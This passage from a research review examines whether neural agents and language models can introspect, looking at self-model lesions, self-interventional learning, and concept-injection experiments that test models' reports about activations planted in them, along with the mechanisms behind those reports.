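Phua also removed the workspace and left the self-model in place. The type-2 AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.49 (the intact figure is lower than 0.92 because Phua averaged the agents differently here). The self-model still received the 64 core activations, so the wiring did not guarantee this result. But the action policy reads the workspace, so removing it also removed information about the cue from the action scores that the self-model receives. The agents' confidence could have stopped tracking their accuracy because the self-model had learned to rely on the workspace, on those scores, or on both.

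The noise experiments tested whether a self-model makes agents more robust. In a harder task, the agents had to remember two cues and report each one when asked. Phua added random noise to the workspace after the agents had stored the cues but before they read them, and measured how much noise it took to reduce accuracy to 75%. A noise level of 1 equals the normal variation of the workspace's activations.

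| Agent | Noise that reduces accuracy to 75% |
|---|---|
| Workspace only | About 0.04 |
| Workspace only, trained with noise | 0.035 |
| Workspace and self-model | More than 0.50 |
| Workspace and self-model, with the self-model switched off after training | More than 0.50 |

The self-model agents were much more robust, and they stayed robust even when the action policy bypassed the self-model. The self-model therefore can't have been protecting them by filtering out noise as they ran. More likely, training with a self-model changed the rest of the agent. The loss for predicting correctness probably also adjusted the weights that write to the workspace.

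In a pilot with five seeds, Phua replaced the self-model with an ordinary compressing layer. The best version was accurate without noise, but its accuracy fell to 75% at a noise level of only 0.023, so compression alone does not seem to explain the robustness. However, these agents lacked the loss for predicting correctness, so either that loss or the self-model could be responsible. Training agents with the loss but without the self-model could separate the two.

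Phua accepts that the self-model's compression may not be the cause of the robustness, but still suggests in the discussion that self-models evolved for "quality control" of what the workspace broadcasts. The results from agents with their self-models switched off are evidence against this suggestion.

### When is a lesion informative?

A lesion is most informative when the network's wiring doesn't make the result predictable. *Domain-specific impairment in metacognitive accuracy following anterior prefrontal lesions* compares people with damage to the front of the prefrontal cortex with healthy people and with patients who had temporal lobe damage. The prefrontal patients did a visual task as well as the healthy group and were equally confident on average, but their confidence was a poorer guide to whether each answer was right. On a memory task, their confidence was as good a guide as the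 healthy group's. Nobody had designed these brains to make visual confidence depend on one region, and the damage could have made confidence less accurate on both tasks or neither.

Someone could run a comparable experiment on Phua's agents by letting the confidence output read both the workspace and the self-model during training. If removing the self-model after training severely reduced type-2 sensitivity, the agent would have learned to rely on the self-model even though it could also read the workspace.

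A small effect would be harder to interpret. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) describes the "Hydra effect" in language models, in which other parts of a model compensate for a disabled component. So a model may have been using a component even if disabling it hardly changes the output. Phua's original agents could not compensate this way, because their confidence had only one source.

### A circuit that supplies its own damage record

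Damage can also provide training data. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* describes a system that disables its own components, records what happens and learns to predict the effects of damage it has not tried. Its designer, Michał Tomaszewski, calls this self-interventional learning.

The main experiments use a circuit with 24 components that turns 12 random numbers into the probability of a "yes". Tomaszewski built it by hand and gave the components anonymous labels, so the learner had to discover their roles. Three components are critical, and five have little or no effect. The other 16 form pairs. In a redundant pair, either component can do the job alone, while a synergistic pair works only if both are active. In a replaceable pair, one component is a spare that can take over from the other.

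The effect of removing something, C, is the average squared change in the output probability, divided by the output's normal variance. The interaction between components i and j is

J = C(i and j) − C(i) − C(j)

The following invented figures show how this distinguishes the types of pair:

| Pair | Effect of removing the first | Effect of removing the second | Effect of removing both | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
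| Unrelated | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Redundant | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.20 | +0.18 |
| Synergistic | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.10 |

The learner always received the effects of removing each component separately. It also received the effects of removing two components together for 4 to 56 randomly chosen pairs, out of 276 possible pairs, and then predicted the effects of removing other pairs. Across 30 seeds, going from 4 pairs to 56 reduced the average error from 0.0335 to 0.0148 and raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects from 0.629 to 0.883. A method meant to choose more informative pairs did no better than random choice.

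Tomaszewski then checked whether the learner needed the correct link between cause and effect. He shuffled the recorded effects among the 56 pairs, so the learner received the same numbers attached to the wrong pairs. Over another 30 seeds, the average error was 0.0740 with shuffled records and 0.0138 with correct ones.

This shows that the predictions depend on real information about the circuit, but it exaggerates the value of the pair trials. In the earlier experiment, a learner with only four pairs had an error of 0.0335, less than half the error with shuffled records. The comparison is rough because the test pairs were different, but it suggests false records are much worse than almost no records.

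### Simple addition is hard to beat

A more demanding comparison is to add the effects of the two single removals. In a separate experiment with 20 seeds, Tomaszewski compared this rule with two learned predictors. The table gives their average errors, first on all the held-out pairs and then on pairs he had selected because their components interact:

| Method | All held-out pairs | Interacting pairs |
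|---|---|---|
| Add the two single effects | 0.0039 | 0.0538 |
| Predictor trained on single removals | 0.0410 | 0.0208 |
| Predictor trained on single and pair removals | 0.0268 | 0.0278 |

Adding the effects of the two single removals was nearly seven times as accurate overall as the better learned predictor, because most pairs hardly interact. Addition did worst on interacting pairs, whose combined effect by definition differs from the sum. Even on those pairs, the predictor trained only on single removals did better than the one also trained on pairs, so the extra training did not help where it was supposed to be needed.

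The learner was better at finding redundant pairs. Tomaszewski ranked pairs by their predicted interaction and scored the ranking by average precision, which is 1 if all the true pairs come first. The learner scored 0.541 for redundant pairs, compared with 0.011 for addition. Addition implies that no pair interacts, so it cannot rank them, and its score is just the share of pairs that are redundant (3 of 276). The learner did far better than chance, though it may have already tested some of the redundant pairs. It also did well at finding replaceable pairs, scoring 0.746 against 0.064 for the comparison method.

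It did not reliably find synergistic pairs. Its average precision was only 0.016, and the difference from addition was not statistically significant. It correctly predicted a negative interaction for 18.3% of the true synergistic pairs and a positive one for 58 of 60 redundant pairs. The result for redundant pairs may partly reflect a general tendency towards positive predictions, since a predictor that always gave a positive interaction would get all the redundant pairs right and all the synergistic ones wrong.

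### Does the self-model improve decisions?

Tomaszewski also tested whether the predictions were useful. At each of nine decisions, the system had to disable one of six pairs and tried to choose the one whose removal would do the least harm. Regret measures how bad the choice was, from 0 for the best pair to 1 for the worst. The alternative to the learned predictor was a direct memory rule, which added up the recorded effects of single removals.

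| Type of decision | Learned predictor | Direct memory |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy matters | 0.012 | 0.329 |
| Synergy matters | 0.561 | 0.522 |
| General | 0.211 | 0.006 |
| All | 0.261 | 0.286 |

The predictor led to better choices than picking at random, which had an average regret of 0.383, but its advantage over direct memory was not statistically significant (p = 0.24). Direct memory is almost perfect when effects add up, but it underestimates the harm of removing both members of a redundant pair, where the predictor does better.

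The overall averages depend on having equal numbers of each type of decision. If half of the decisions were general and a quarter were of each of the other two types, the average regret would be 0.249 with the predictor and 0.216 with direct memory. Tomaszewski accepts that a simple rule can be better when effects are nearly additive, and suggests that a practical system may need to choose between the two.

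Results were also mixed in experiments on trained image networks, where the system learned to predict which repairs would protect the network against later damage. On Fashion-MNIST, using these predictions to choose repairs gave 0.5 percentage points more accuracy after damage than choosing the best of a few repairs tested directly. On CIFAR-10, the difference was close to zero across 82 seeds, although the predictions were fairly good, with a rank correlation of about 0.69. Dropout, a standard method that silences random units during training, gave 4.4 points more accuracy than the learned repairs. Accurate predictions about damage therefore did not necessarily make a network more robust.

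### Is the predictor part of the network?

The learner in the main experiments is a set of decision trees, which make predictions through a series of yes-or-no splits. The trees are a separate program from the 24-component circuit, and training them does not change the circuit. Other parts of the software choose the pairs, disable them and record the effects. The experiments therefore address the title's question, whether neural networks can learn by experimenting on themselves, only if the trees, the circuit and the other software count as one system.

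There is some justification for calling the trees a self-model. The second-order networks that place bets are also separate from the networks they evaluate, and the larger system does use the trees' predictions to decide which components to disable. But a second-order network receives the first network's current activity, whereas the trees receive descriptions of components and give the same prediction for a pair of components whatever the circuit is doing. The trees therefore model how the circuit is organised but don't monitor its activity.

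Being part of the same system as the circuit also doesn't improve the trees' predictions. A researcher could copy the damage record to another computer, fit the same kind of trees there and get equally good predictions. Tomaszewski uses "self-knowledge" only in a predictive sense and doesn't claim that the system has introspection or privileged access.

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model can learn to predict the effects of interventions on its own activations better than another model can. For example, they took activations from a model processing "Rome is the capital of", inserted them while it processed "Paris is the capital of", and recorded whether its answer changed from France to Italy. They then trained two models to predict such results for Qwen3-8B. A copy of Qwen3-8B got 64.0% exactly right,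 compared with 54.1% for Llama-3.1-8B, a different model of similar size. Without this training, Qwen3-8B got only 5.0% right.

This is better evidence that being the same network helps, but the two networks are not quite the same after training, because Li and colleagues keep the target model fixed while they train the copy to explain it. They acknowledge that this is not self-explanation in the strictest sense. A model with similar activations also seems to interpret the target's activations about as well as a copy of the target does. When they trained models to describe what activates particular features inside Llama-3.1-8B, a copy of that model scored 76.2 out of 100, its close relative Llama-3-8B scored 77.0, and the less similar Qwen3-8B scored 70.3.

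## Asking language models about planted activations

Li and colleagues had to train their models to predict the effects of an intervention. Lindsey asked whether a model can report an intervention on its own activations without such training. He used concept injection, which plants a known pattern in the activations, so he could check the model's report against that pattern.

### How concept injection works

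A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next one. For each token it keeps a list of activations, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Concept injection changes this list:

1. The researcher asks the model to "Tell me about dust", for example, and records its activations just before it answers.
2. The researcher subtracts the average activations for the same request about other words. The remainder is a pattern specific to "dust".
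3. In a new conversation, the researcher tells the model that its activations may contain injected "thoughts", then asks whether it detects one and what it is about. While the model reads this question and answers it, the researcher adds the "dust" pattern at one layer, multiplied by a chosen strength.
4. On control trials, the researcher asks the same question and adds nothing.

An answer counts as a success only if it is coherent, names the right concept, and reports an injection before mentioning the concept. The order matters because a model that mentioned the concept first could infer the injection from its own text.

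Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials with 50 randomly chosen words, at the best layer and strength of the many Lindsey tried. The publicly released Claude models gave no false alarms in 100 control trials. A model with a true false-alarm rate of 3% would give none in 100 trials about 5% of the time, so the rate is probably low but need not be zero. Lindsey ran the tests before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the results describe older models than those in use today.

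The model failed in several ways. When the injection was weak, it usually answered no. Sometimes the concept still appeared in its denial, as when it wrote that it detected nothing and that the ocean remained calm. When the injection was strong, the concept dominated the answer, and the model wrote that it saw a speck of dust. When Lindsey injected "amphitheaters" at a late layer, the model first answered no, then wrote the word, and only then changed its answer. The rule about order excludes cases like this.

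Random patterns worked much less well than concept patterns. They had to be as large as a concept pattern at strength 8, compared with the usual 2, and even then the model reported only 9 out of 100, so the size of the disturbance is not all that matters. Concept patterns with their sign reversed worked about as well as the originals at strength 4. The words the model then gave had no discernible connection to anything, so a model can evidently report an injection without being able to identify it.

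### Telling an injection from a text

An injected pattern might make the model misread its input, since the patterns come from activations that text produced. Lindsey tested this by injecting the pattern for an unrelated word while the model read a sentence. When he asked about their thoughts, all the models did substantially better than chance at naming the injected word, and they still copied out the sentence when asked to.

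*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) adapts the test to models that also take images. On every trial, the model receives a picture, names its main object, and reports whether it detects an injected thought. A comparison condition, in which the model only names the object, measures how often an injection alone changes the answer.

In another experiment, Lindsey wrote an unrelated word, "bread", as the model's reply. When he asked about it, the model called the reply an accident. If he had injected the "bread" pattern before the reply, the model said it had meant to say the word. This resembles Wu and Xiao's experiment, in which they trained agents to check an echo of their messages, and it leaves a similar question open. The model may compare the word with what it was about to say, or the injection may just make "bread" seem to fit the conversation.

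### The bias towards "yes"

Any disturbance to a model's activations might make it more likely to answer "yes", whatever the question. After answering "yes", the model has to name something, and the injected pattern makes the right word more likely. Together, these two effects could look like introspection.

Injecting a word's activation into a model can easily make the model name that word. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) describes tests on Mamba-3 and Nemotron in which the evaluator wrote most of the answer: "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about the word". The model only had to add the next token. Mamba-3's top choice was the injected word for 49 of 101 words, and Nemotron's was for 93 of 99. Injecting "lightning" moved it from 18,967th to first among Mamba-3's possible next tokens. The paper acknowledges that neither model had to detect anything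 to do this.

Whether a model's "yes" is evidence that it detected an injected thought depends on whether the injection also makes it say "yes" to other questions. Lindsey injected the same patterns while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions that it normally answers with "no", and it did not say "yes" more often. But counting answers can miss a general bias towards "yes" that is too small to change the answers to the unrelated questions. Before choosing a token, a model gives each candidate a score, called a logit. Suppose "no" leads "yes" by 5 points when the model is asked about injected thoughts, and by 8 points when it is asked whether 1 + 1 = 3. An injection that shifts both questions 6 points towards "yes" changes only the first answer.

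*Introspection or confusion?*, a forum post, reports this pattern in Mistral-Small, a 22-billion-parameter model. At a medium injection strength, the model answered yes when asked about injected thoughts and no when asked whether 1 + 1 = 3. But the scores for "yes" on both questions had been rising together, and with a stronger injection the model sometimes agreed that 1 + 1 = 3. The post suggests that disturbing the model makes it less certain, so a large lead for "no" shrinks towards zero.

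Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, measured the bias in Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, at 40 combinations of layer and strength. For each combination, they recorded how far the injection moved the model towards "yes" on the question about injected thoughts and on factual questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The correlation between the two shifts was 0.999.

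The shifts were also the same size, with an average difference of −0.006 logits and an uncertainty of 0.033. The correlation alone could not show this, because it would also be compatible with factual questions moving only a tenth as far. The model's answer about its thoughts therefore reflected only a general push towards "yes". An appendix to the paper gives the same figures but concludes that there was no such push, which makes little sense if the control question shifted along with the question about thoughts.

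It is unclear how far this applies to Claude. Lindsey's check on unrelated questions counts in Claude's favour, but he compared answers rather than scores, and outside researchers can't repeat the experiment because they have no access to Claude's activations. Results in medium-sized open models are mixed. A commenter on *Introspection or confusion?* found that in Gemma 2 27B, some concepts moved the answer to the question about thoughts to "yes" at a strength that left the answer to the control question at "no". For other concepts, the two answers moved together.

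### Asking where instead of whether

*Introspection via localization*, a 2025 post by Victor Godet, introduced a question that avoids the problem by asking the model where a concept was injected. The model reads five numbered sentences, and the researcher adds a concept pattern to its activations on one of them. The researcher also writes the start of the answer, which says that the model has detected an injected thought in sentence number …, and the model supplies the number.

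A bias towards "yes" cannot help, because the "yes" is already in the text and the model chooses only among numbers. A preference for one number doesn't help either, because the researcher injects the pattern into each of the five sentences in turn. A model that always answers "3" is therefore right one time in five, which is chance.

According to the post, models do better than chance at about 1 billion parameters and above, and improve with size. Gemma 3 27B got 98% of 50 predictions right when the injection came at layer 18 of 62. Hahami and colleagues found a similar trend, except that their smallest model failed. Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters scored at most 20%, about 65% and about 88% at each model's best layer and injection strength. They also asked models which of two sentences had received the stronger injection. With abstract concepts, Gemma models with 2, 4 and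 26 billion parameters were right about 85%, 90% and 95% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

*Introspection via localization* overstates its case in claiming that high accuracy on this task can't be faked. A commenter kept the injections but asked Qwen 2.5 14B which sentence was abstract, and the model picked the altered sentence at least as often as it had with the original question. Many of the injected patterns came from pairs such as "dog" and "animal", so they may have made a sentence seem more abstract. If so, the model could find the altered sentence by how abstract it seemed, without representing any change to its own activations. The injections didn't make the model name the altered sentence regardless of the question, because its answers were at chance when it was asked which sentence it preferred.

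A stricter test would put an out-of-place word in one sentence and the injection in another. A model that responds only to oddness should have trouble distinguishing the two sentences. Singh and colleagues report a similar confusion in the yes-or-no version of the test, where a prompt that pushes a model towards a concept often makes it report an injection when there was none.

### Training a model to find the injection

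Hahami and colleagues also fine-tuned their models, training them further on a narrow task. Each example had ten sentences, one of them with an injection, and the model learned to give that sentence's number. A second version of the training also taught it to name the concept. The table gives average accuracy over all the layers and strengths they tested. Guessing would give 10% for localisation and 50% for comparing strengths, a task the models never trained on.

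| | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localisation, untrained | 9.6% | 14.4% | 16.8% |
| Localisation, trained on numbers | 60.6% | 34.7% | 28.3% |
| Localisation, trained on numbers and names | 55.5% | 20.2% | 21.4% |
| Comparison, untrained | 30.2% | 41.6% | 44.1% |
| Comparison, trained on numbers | 47.8% | 42.5% | 48.1% |
| Comparison, trained on numbers and names | 52.2% | 41.6% | 46.9% |

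Training on concepts raised localisation in the smallest model from 9.6% to 60.6%. Training on random patterns instead raised it only to 14.9%, so training on disturbances in general does not explain the rise.

After training, the model scored 52.2% on the comparison task, which is hardly better than guessing. Hahami and colleagues present this as a gain of 22 points on a task the model had never trained on, because the untrained model scored 30.2%. That starting score is strange. They swap the two strengths halfway through each trial, so a model that always names the same sentence gets exactly 50%. A score of 30.2% would mean that the untrained model usually picked the weaker injection, and reversing its answers would have given 69.8%. The best combination of layer and strengths, where the small model went from 49.9% to 100%, is better evidence that the skill carried over.

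After training, the smallest model was the best at localisation on average, which reverses the usual trend with size. This may be because the training injections came at layers 0 to 15, which cover the whole of the 1-billion-parameter model but only about half of the 8-billion-parameter one, while the test averages over the full depth of each. The averages also include injections so late in the network that they can hardly influence the answer, which lowers all the scores.

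Every training example contained an injection, and the text before the answer always said that the model had detected one. The models therefore learned to locate an injection but not to tell whether one was present.

Fonseca Rivera (2025), in *Training Introspective Behavior*, trained that second ability in DeepSeek-7B. Half of the examples had an injection, at the last token of the question only, and the model learned to say that it detected a thought about the injected word. In the other half it learned to say that it detected nothing. Training used 40 words and four strengths. The test used 20 new words:

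| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Said yes and named the right word, all words and strengths | 1 of 240 | 168 of 240 |
| Same, new words at the lowest strength | – | 17 of 20 (85%) |
| Same, new words at all strengths | – | 56 of 80 (70%) |
| False alarms | 4 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

The top row uses the paper's overall success rate of 70%. The paper's separate rates for the training words (77.5%) and the new words (70%) would give a slightly higher total of 180. At every injection strength, the model reported detecting something on 95% of trials with new words, but stronger injections made it worse at naming the word, partly because it began to repeat itself.

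The absence of false alarms is weaker evidence than it seems. The training used five wordings of the question, and each control trial contained only the question. If the test used the same wordings, the 60 control trials had only five different inputs. There were also no control questions on other subjects, so the trained model might report a thought whenever something disturbs its activity, whatever the question. Fonseca Rivera claims only that the model learned to translate patterns into words and that this extends to new patterns, and leaves open whether the model represents its own state as unusual.

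### Signals that do not reach the answer

An untrained model may carry information about an injection and still answer no when asked about it. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) looked for such information in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. As a language model reads, it stores intermediate results for each token and uses them to compute later ones. The researchers injected a concept only while the model processed the first part of a conversation, whose wording they had fixed in advance, then stopped the injection and asked about it. The visible text was the same with and without the injection, and nothing disturbed the model while it read the question, so any information about the injection had to come from the stored results.

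With a plain question, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt also contained a document explaining how a model could in principle access its earlier states, the injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%.

A uniform bias towards "yes" doesn't explain this result. The rise from 0.8% to 39.9% corresponds to about 4.4 logits, and a uniform bias would shift the answers to other questions by the same amount. Factual questions with obvious answers moved by less than 0.2 percentage points, but this is weak evidence, because a shift of 4.4 logits would be too small to notice on a question where "yes" starts at one in a million. Questions with no clear answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, are more informative. The model said yes to these about half the time, and the same shift would have raised that to almost 99%, but they moved by 8 points at most.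 However, questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, moved by up to 26 points.

The stored results also contained information about which concept had been planted. When the model was given a shuffled list of nine concepts, its scores at a late layer identified "programming" almost every time under the best prompt, but never "cats" or "bread".

To see where the information went, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues read each layer's activations as if they were the model's final output. Signs of detection appeared around layer 48 of 64 and were strongest between layers 58 and 62, where "yes" came close to 100% after an injection. They then weakened sharply in the last two or three layers. This is evidence for claim (b), that an observer can read the information, even though the model itself usually answered no.

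The effect of the prompt is hard to explain. A vague question about whether some concept seemed especially salient worked better than an accurate description of the injection. It worked best of all when the researchers added meaningless filler text. Telling the model, falsely, that they had changed its weights worked about as well as telling it the truth, so its answers don't seem to depend on what kind of change took place. The document on introspection also had opposite effects on different models. The table shows the average of the accuracy with and without an injection, for which chance is 50%:

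| | Qwen 32B | Qwen 72B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No document | 50.1% | 55% | 75.2% |
| Document on introspection | 69.6% | 88.6% | 37.9% |

With the document, Llama was more likely to say yes when there had been no injection than when there had been one.

In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Emilio Ferrara found a wider gap between what could be read from models' activations and what the models reported. Ferrara altered the computation of eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters and asked them whether anything had changed. Across 11,216 pairs of altered and unaltered trials, the models' answers distinguished the two no better than chance (AUROC 0.5007). A linear probe on the same activations was right 95.8% of the time in one model and 75.0% in another. A model fine-tuned for the task correctly identified all 100 altered trials and all 100 unaltered ones.

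One of the eight, Qwen2.5-7B, gave the same answer on every trial that Ferrara could score, so its answers could not distinguish trials with a change from trials without one. Its confidence in that answer did distinguish them, with an AUROC of 0.647, because it was lower after a change. A general disruption could also lower confidence, so this need not mean that the model had information about the change itself. The result still shows why a yes-or-no question can miss something that a graded measure picks up. This may also partly explain why models of this size fail here but succeed at localisation, where a fixed answer cannot be mistaken for an honest one.

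### Predicting one's own answers

In a self-prediction test, a model has to say what it would do, without anyone planting an activation. In *Looking Inward*, Felix Binder and colleagues asked models, for example, what the second letter of their answer would be if they had to name the next country after Laos, Peru and Fiji. A model that would answer "Togo" should say "o". It has to reply at once, without writing out "Togo" first.

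Untrained models did little better than someone who always gives the most common answer. After fine-tuning on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, GPT-4o's accuracy on new kinds of task rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. To find out whether this took more than studying the examples, Binder and colleagues trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour:

| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Predicts itself | Other model predicts it |
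|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Both models have the advantage, so it can't be due to one being more capable. More data did not close the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples.

The model's predictions also changed when its behaviour did. Binder and colleagues fine-tuned the self-predicting GPT-4o on answers from another company's model, without any further training in self-prediction. On questions where its behaviour had changed, it predicted its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%. A model that had only memorised facts about itself should have predicted its old behaviour more often than its new behaviour.

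This is good evidence of privileged access, but the model may only be running through its answer internally and reading off the letter, as Singh and colleagues suggest. Consistent with this, the models failed when the answer depended on a long text, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write, and training did not consistently help them on other tests of self-knowledge.

It is also unclear whether the predictor has to be the same model or only a similar one. GPT-4o and Llama come from different companies. Li and colleagues found that a closely related model could describe the original's features about as well as a copy could. Training an earlier version of Llama to predict Llama 3.1 70B would show how much of the advantage comes from similarity.

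### Size, assistant training and fine-tuning

Among the Claude models, Opus 4 and 4.1 were the best at reporting injections, but for the others Lindsey found no strong link between general ability and success. The later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant made a clearer difference. Models without it often reported injections on control trials, and none named the right concept more often than it gave a false alarm. Versions of Claude trained to avoid refusals also sometimes gave many false alarms, but for a few older models these versions did better than the public ones, which tended to avoid taking part. A low score can therefore reflect how a model has learned to talk about itself.

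Size has a clearer effect on localisation and perhaps on self-prediction, where GPT-3.5, the weakest model tested, had an advantage of only 0.8 points over the models it was compared with. Fine-tuning can matter more than size. On the ten-sentence task, the fine-tuned model with 1 billion parameters averaged 60.6%, while the 8-billion-parameter model without fine-tuning averaged 16.8%. Small models can evidently learn this skill, but ordinary training gives them little of it.

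Singh and colleagues tested only models that had not been fine-tuned for the task, because fine-tuning may give a model a mechanism for that one task. The next test would be to ask the fine-tuned models about activity that nobody planted, such as a conflict between two possible answers. Neither Fonseca Rivera nor Hahami and colleagues tried this, and both call the step from planted to natural activity an open question.

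## What produces the language models' reports

Lindsey showed that some models can report planted activations, but not how a pattern added halfway through the network leads the model to answer "yes". He later worked with Macar, Yang and colleagues to trace part of this process in Gemma 3 27B, an open model with 62 layers (*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, 2026). They injected 500 concepts at layer 37. The model reported an injection on about 39% of these trials and never on control trials.

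In each layer of such a model, attention moves information between tokens, and then an MLP, a small feed-forward network, processes each token separately. Macar and colleagues replaced the output of one attention or MLP component at a time, in the layers after the injection, with its average from runs without an injection. Replacing attention output had little effect on detection in any layer. Replacing the MLP output in layer 45 cut detection from 39.0% to 24.2%, the largest drop for any layer.

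### Features that hold back a "yes"

Macar and colleagues studied the MLPs using transcoders, which are separately trained networks that imitate an MLP with many simpler units called features. As candidate gates, they took the 200 features that most strongly push the answer towards "No" and away from "Yes". A typical gate is most active when there is no injection, and an injection reduces its activity.

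Holding the gates at their normal level during an injection cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Giving them their turned-down values when there was no injection made the model report an injection on up to 25.1% of trials. The gates therefore account for a good part of the effect, but not all. The 200 features that push most strongly towards "Yes" made no such difference, so an injection seems to work mainly by reducing the push towards "No" rather than by increasing the push towards "Yes".

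The features that turn the gates down, which Macar and colleagues call evidence carriers, are mostly in the layers just after the injection. There are hundreds of thousands of them, and each becomes more active as the injection gets stronger in one particular direction. Some are specific to a concept, such as a feature for geological terms that responds to "granite", while others respond to interjections. Switching off all the carriers for the main gate roughly doubled the gate's activity during an injection. Switching off only the top-ranked carriers had little effect on how often the model reported an injection.

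The main gate's response is shaped like an upside-down V. It peaks when the activations are unchanged and falls whether the researcher adds a pattern or subtracts it. Suppose one carrier outputs x when the injection x is positive, another outputs −x when x is negative, and both otherwise output 0. If the gate outputs 1 minus their total, it outputs 1 with no injection and 0.2 for an injection of either 0.8 or −0.8. The near-tie flag built from three ordinary units works the same way.

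Macar and colleagues took pairs of concepts that the model usually detected and injected the difference between them in both directions. Both directions led to reports in 23.3% of these pairs, compared with 3.2% of pairs that the model usually missed. A simple push towards "yes" would not produce this result, because if adding a pattern pushes the model towards "yes", subtracting it should push the model towards "no".

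### The training stage that brings the ability

The gates seem to develop during assistant training. Before that training, Gemma reported an injection in about 40% of trials that had one and 42.3% of trials that didn't, and the main gate's upside-down V was much weaker.

To find the stage responsible, Macar and colleagues used OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers have released a version from each stage. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate good answers. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it receives two answers to the same request and learns to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. The team also trained versions of their own on 5,000 pairs of answers. The table shows how often each version reported an injection when there was one, minus how often it did so when there was not:

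| Version of OLMo | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Released version after supervised fine-tuning | −11.5 |
| Released version after DPO | +9.8 |
| Team's own DPO | +14.4 |
| Team's own, imitating only the better answers | −13.5 |
| Team's own DPO with shuffled preferences | +0.6 |
| Team's own DPO with reversed preferences | −21.8 |

The ability, then, depends on the model learning to prefer one answer to another. The topic of the training data seems to matter much less, since every type of data produced some of the ability by itself. Macar and colleagues did not find out why preference training has this effect. It may mainly teach the model to answer "no" reliably when nothing has been injected. A model that often says "yes" without an injection has no default "no" for an injection to change. OLMo's false alarms fell to almost zero after DPO, which fits this explanation.

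That "no" can also be too strong. Assistant training teaches models to refuse some requests, and a single direction in Gemma's activations largely controls this. When the team removed that direction, detection at a weaker injection strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3%. The gates kept their upside-down V, so they are not just part of the refusal mechanism. In another experiment, the team trained one fixed pattern and added it to the model's activations on every trial. This raised detection of new concepts by 74.7 percentage points, with no false alarms. The team thinks the pattern mainly makes the model more assertive, which would mean the model already had most of what it needed to detect the injections.

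### A gate for whether and a router for where

A transcoder only approximates the MLP it imitates, and Macar and colleagues relied on another language model to score free-form answers. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*. They studied the model's own attention heads, the separate parts that make up a layer's attention, and used a task with only eleven possible answers. The model reads ten labelled words, and the researchers add a concept pattern to its activations on one of them or on none. The model has to answer with the label of the altered word or "none", and only the first token of its answer is scored.

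Zou and colleagues found 32 gate heads in the middle layers that affect whether the model reports a position, and one or two router heads in a later layer that affect which position it reports. To switch a head off, they gave it the output it has for the same text without an injection. The table shows how often each model answered "none", averaged over six ways of labelling the words:

| | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
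|---|---|---|---|
| Injection | 37.7% | 25.3% | 23.8% |
| Injection, gate heads off | 81.5% | 60.7% | 80.7% |
| Injection, router heads off | 49.3% | 31.6% | 38.2% |
| No injection | 89.4% | 62.8% | 87.8% |

With the gate heads switched off, the models answered "none" almost as often as they did without an injection. Switching off the router heads had a much smaller effect on how often the models answered "none", but it made them name the right position less often.

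The gate heads can also trigger a report when nothing has been injected. When Zou and colleagues replaced the gate heads' outputs on such trials with those from an injected run, Gemma reported a position 62.6% of the time, up from 12.2%. They then took the gate heads' outputs from a run with an injection at one position and the router heads' outputs from a run with an injection at another, and used both in a run without an injection. In all three models, 38–40% of answers named the position from the router heads' run and only 3–5% named the position from the gate heads' run.

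The researchers found the gate heads by searching for a set of 32 heads that changed the answer, so we would expect these heads to change it. But random sets of 32 heads from the same layers changed it less, and the gate heads the researchers chose using one way of labelling the words also worked with the other five.

The two teams use the word "gate" differently. Macar and colleagues' gates promote "No" until an injection reduces their activity, whereas Zou and colleagues' gate heads carry a signal that promotes a report. Unlike Zou and colleagues, Macar and colleagues found no single attention head that mattered, probably because they injected the pattern while the model was answering, so it was already present where the answer formed. Zou and colleagues injected it on an earlier word, and only attention can carry information between tokens.

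### Detection without identification

A model may detect an injection without identifying the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two of the largest open models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer for each measure, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of its coherent answers and named the right concept in 13.9%. For Llama, the figures were 31.7% and 12.9%. Neither model gave a false alarm in its control trials (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama).

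The wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concept. "Apple" was the most common wrong guess for both models, making up 74.8% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses and 21.3% of Llama's. Qwen's other wrong guesses were more concrete and more pleasant than the injected words. "Apple" may be Qwen's default word, since the model gives it a probability of 97% when asked to name a word.

Lederman and Mahowald also found ways to change naming more than detection. When they wrote the concept word into the conversation as the model's own reply before asking the question, correct naming rose by up to 17.7 percentage points and detection by at most 11.4. When they stopped the injection before Qwen answered, detection hardly changed, but Qwen mentioned the right concept much less often if the injection was in a later layer. Wrong guesses also came earlier, about 12 words into Qwen's answer, while right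 ones came after about 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer.

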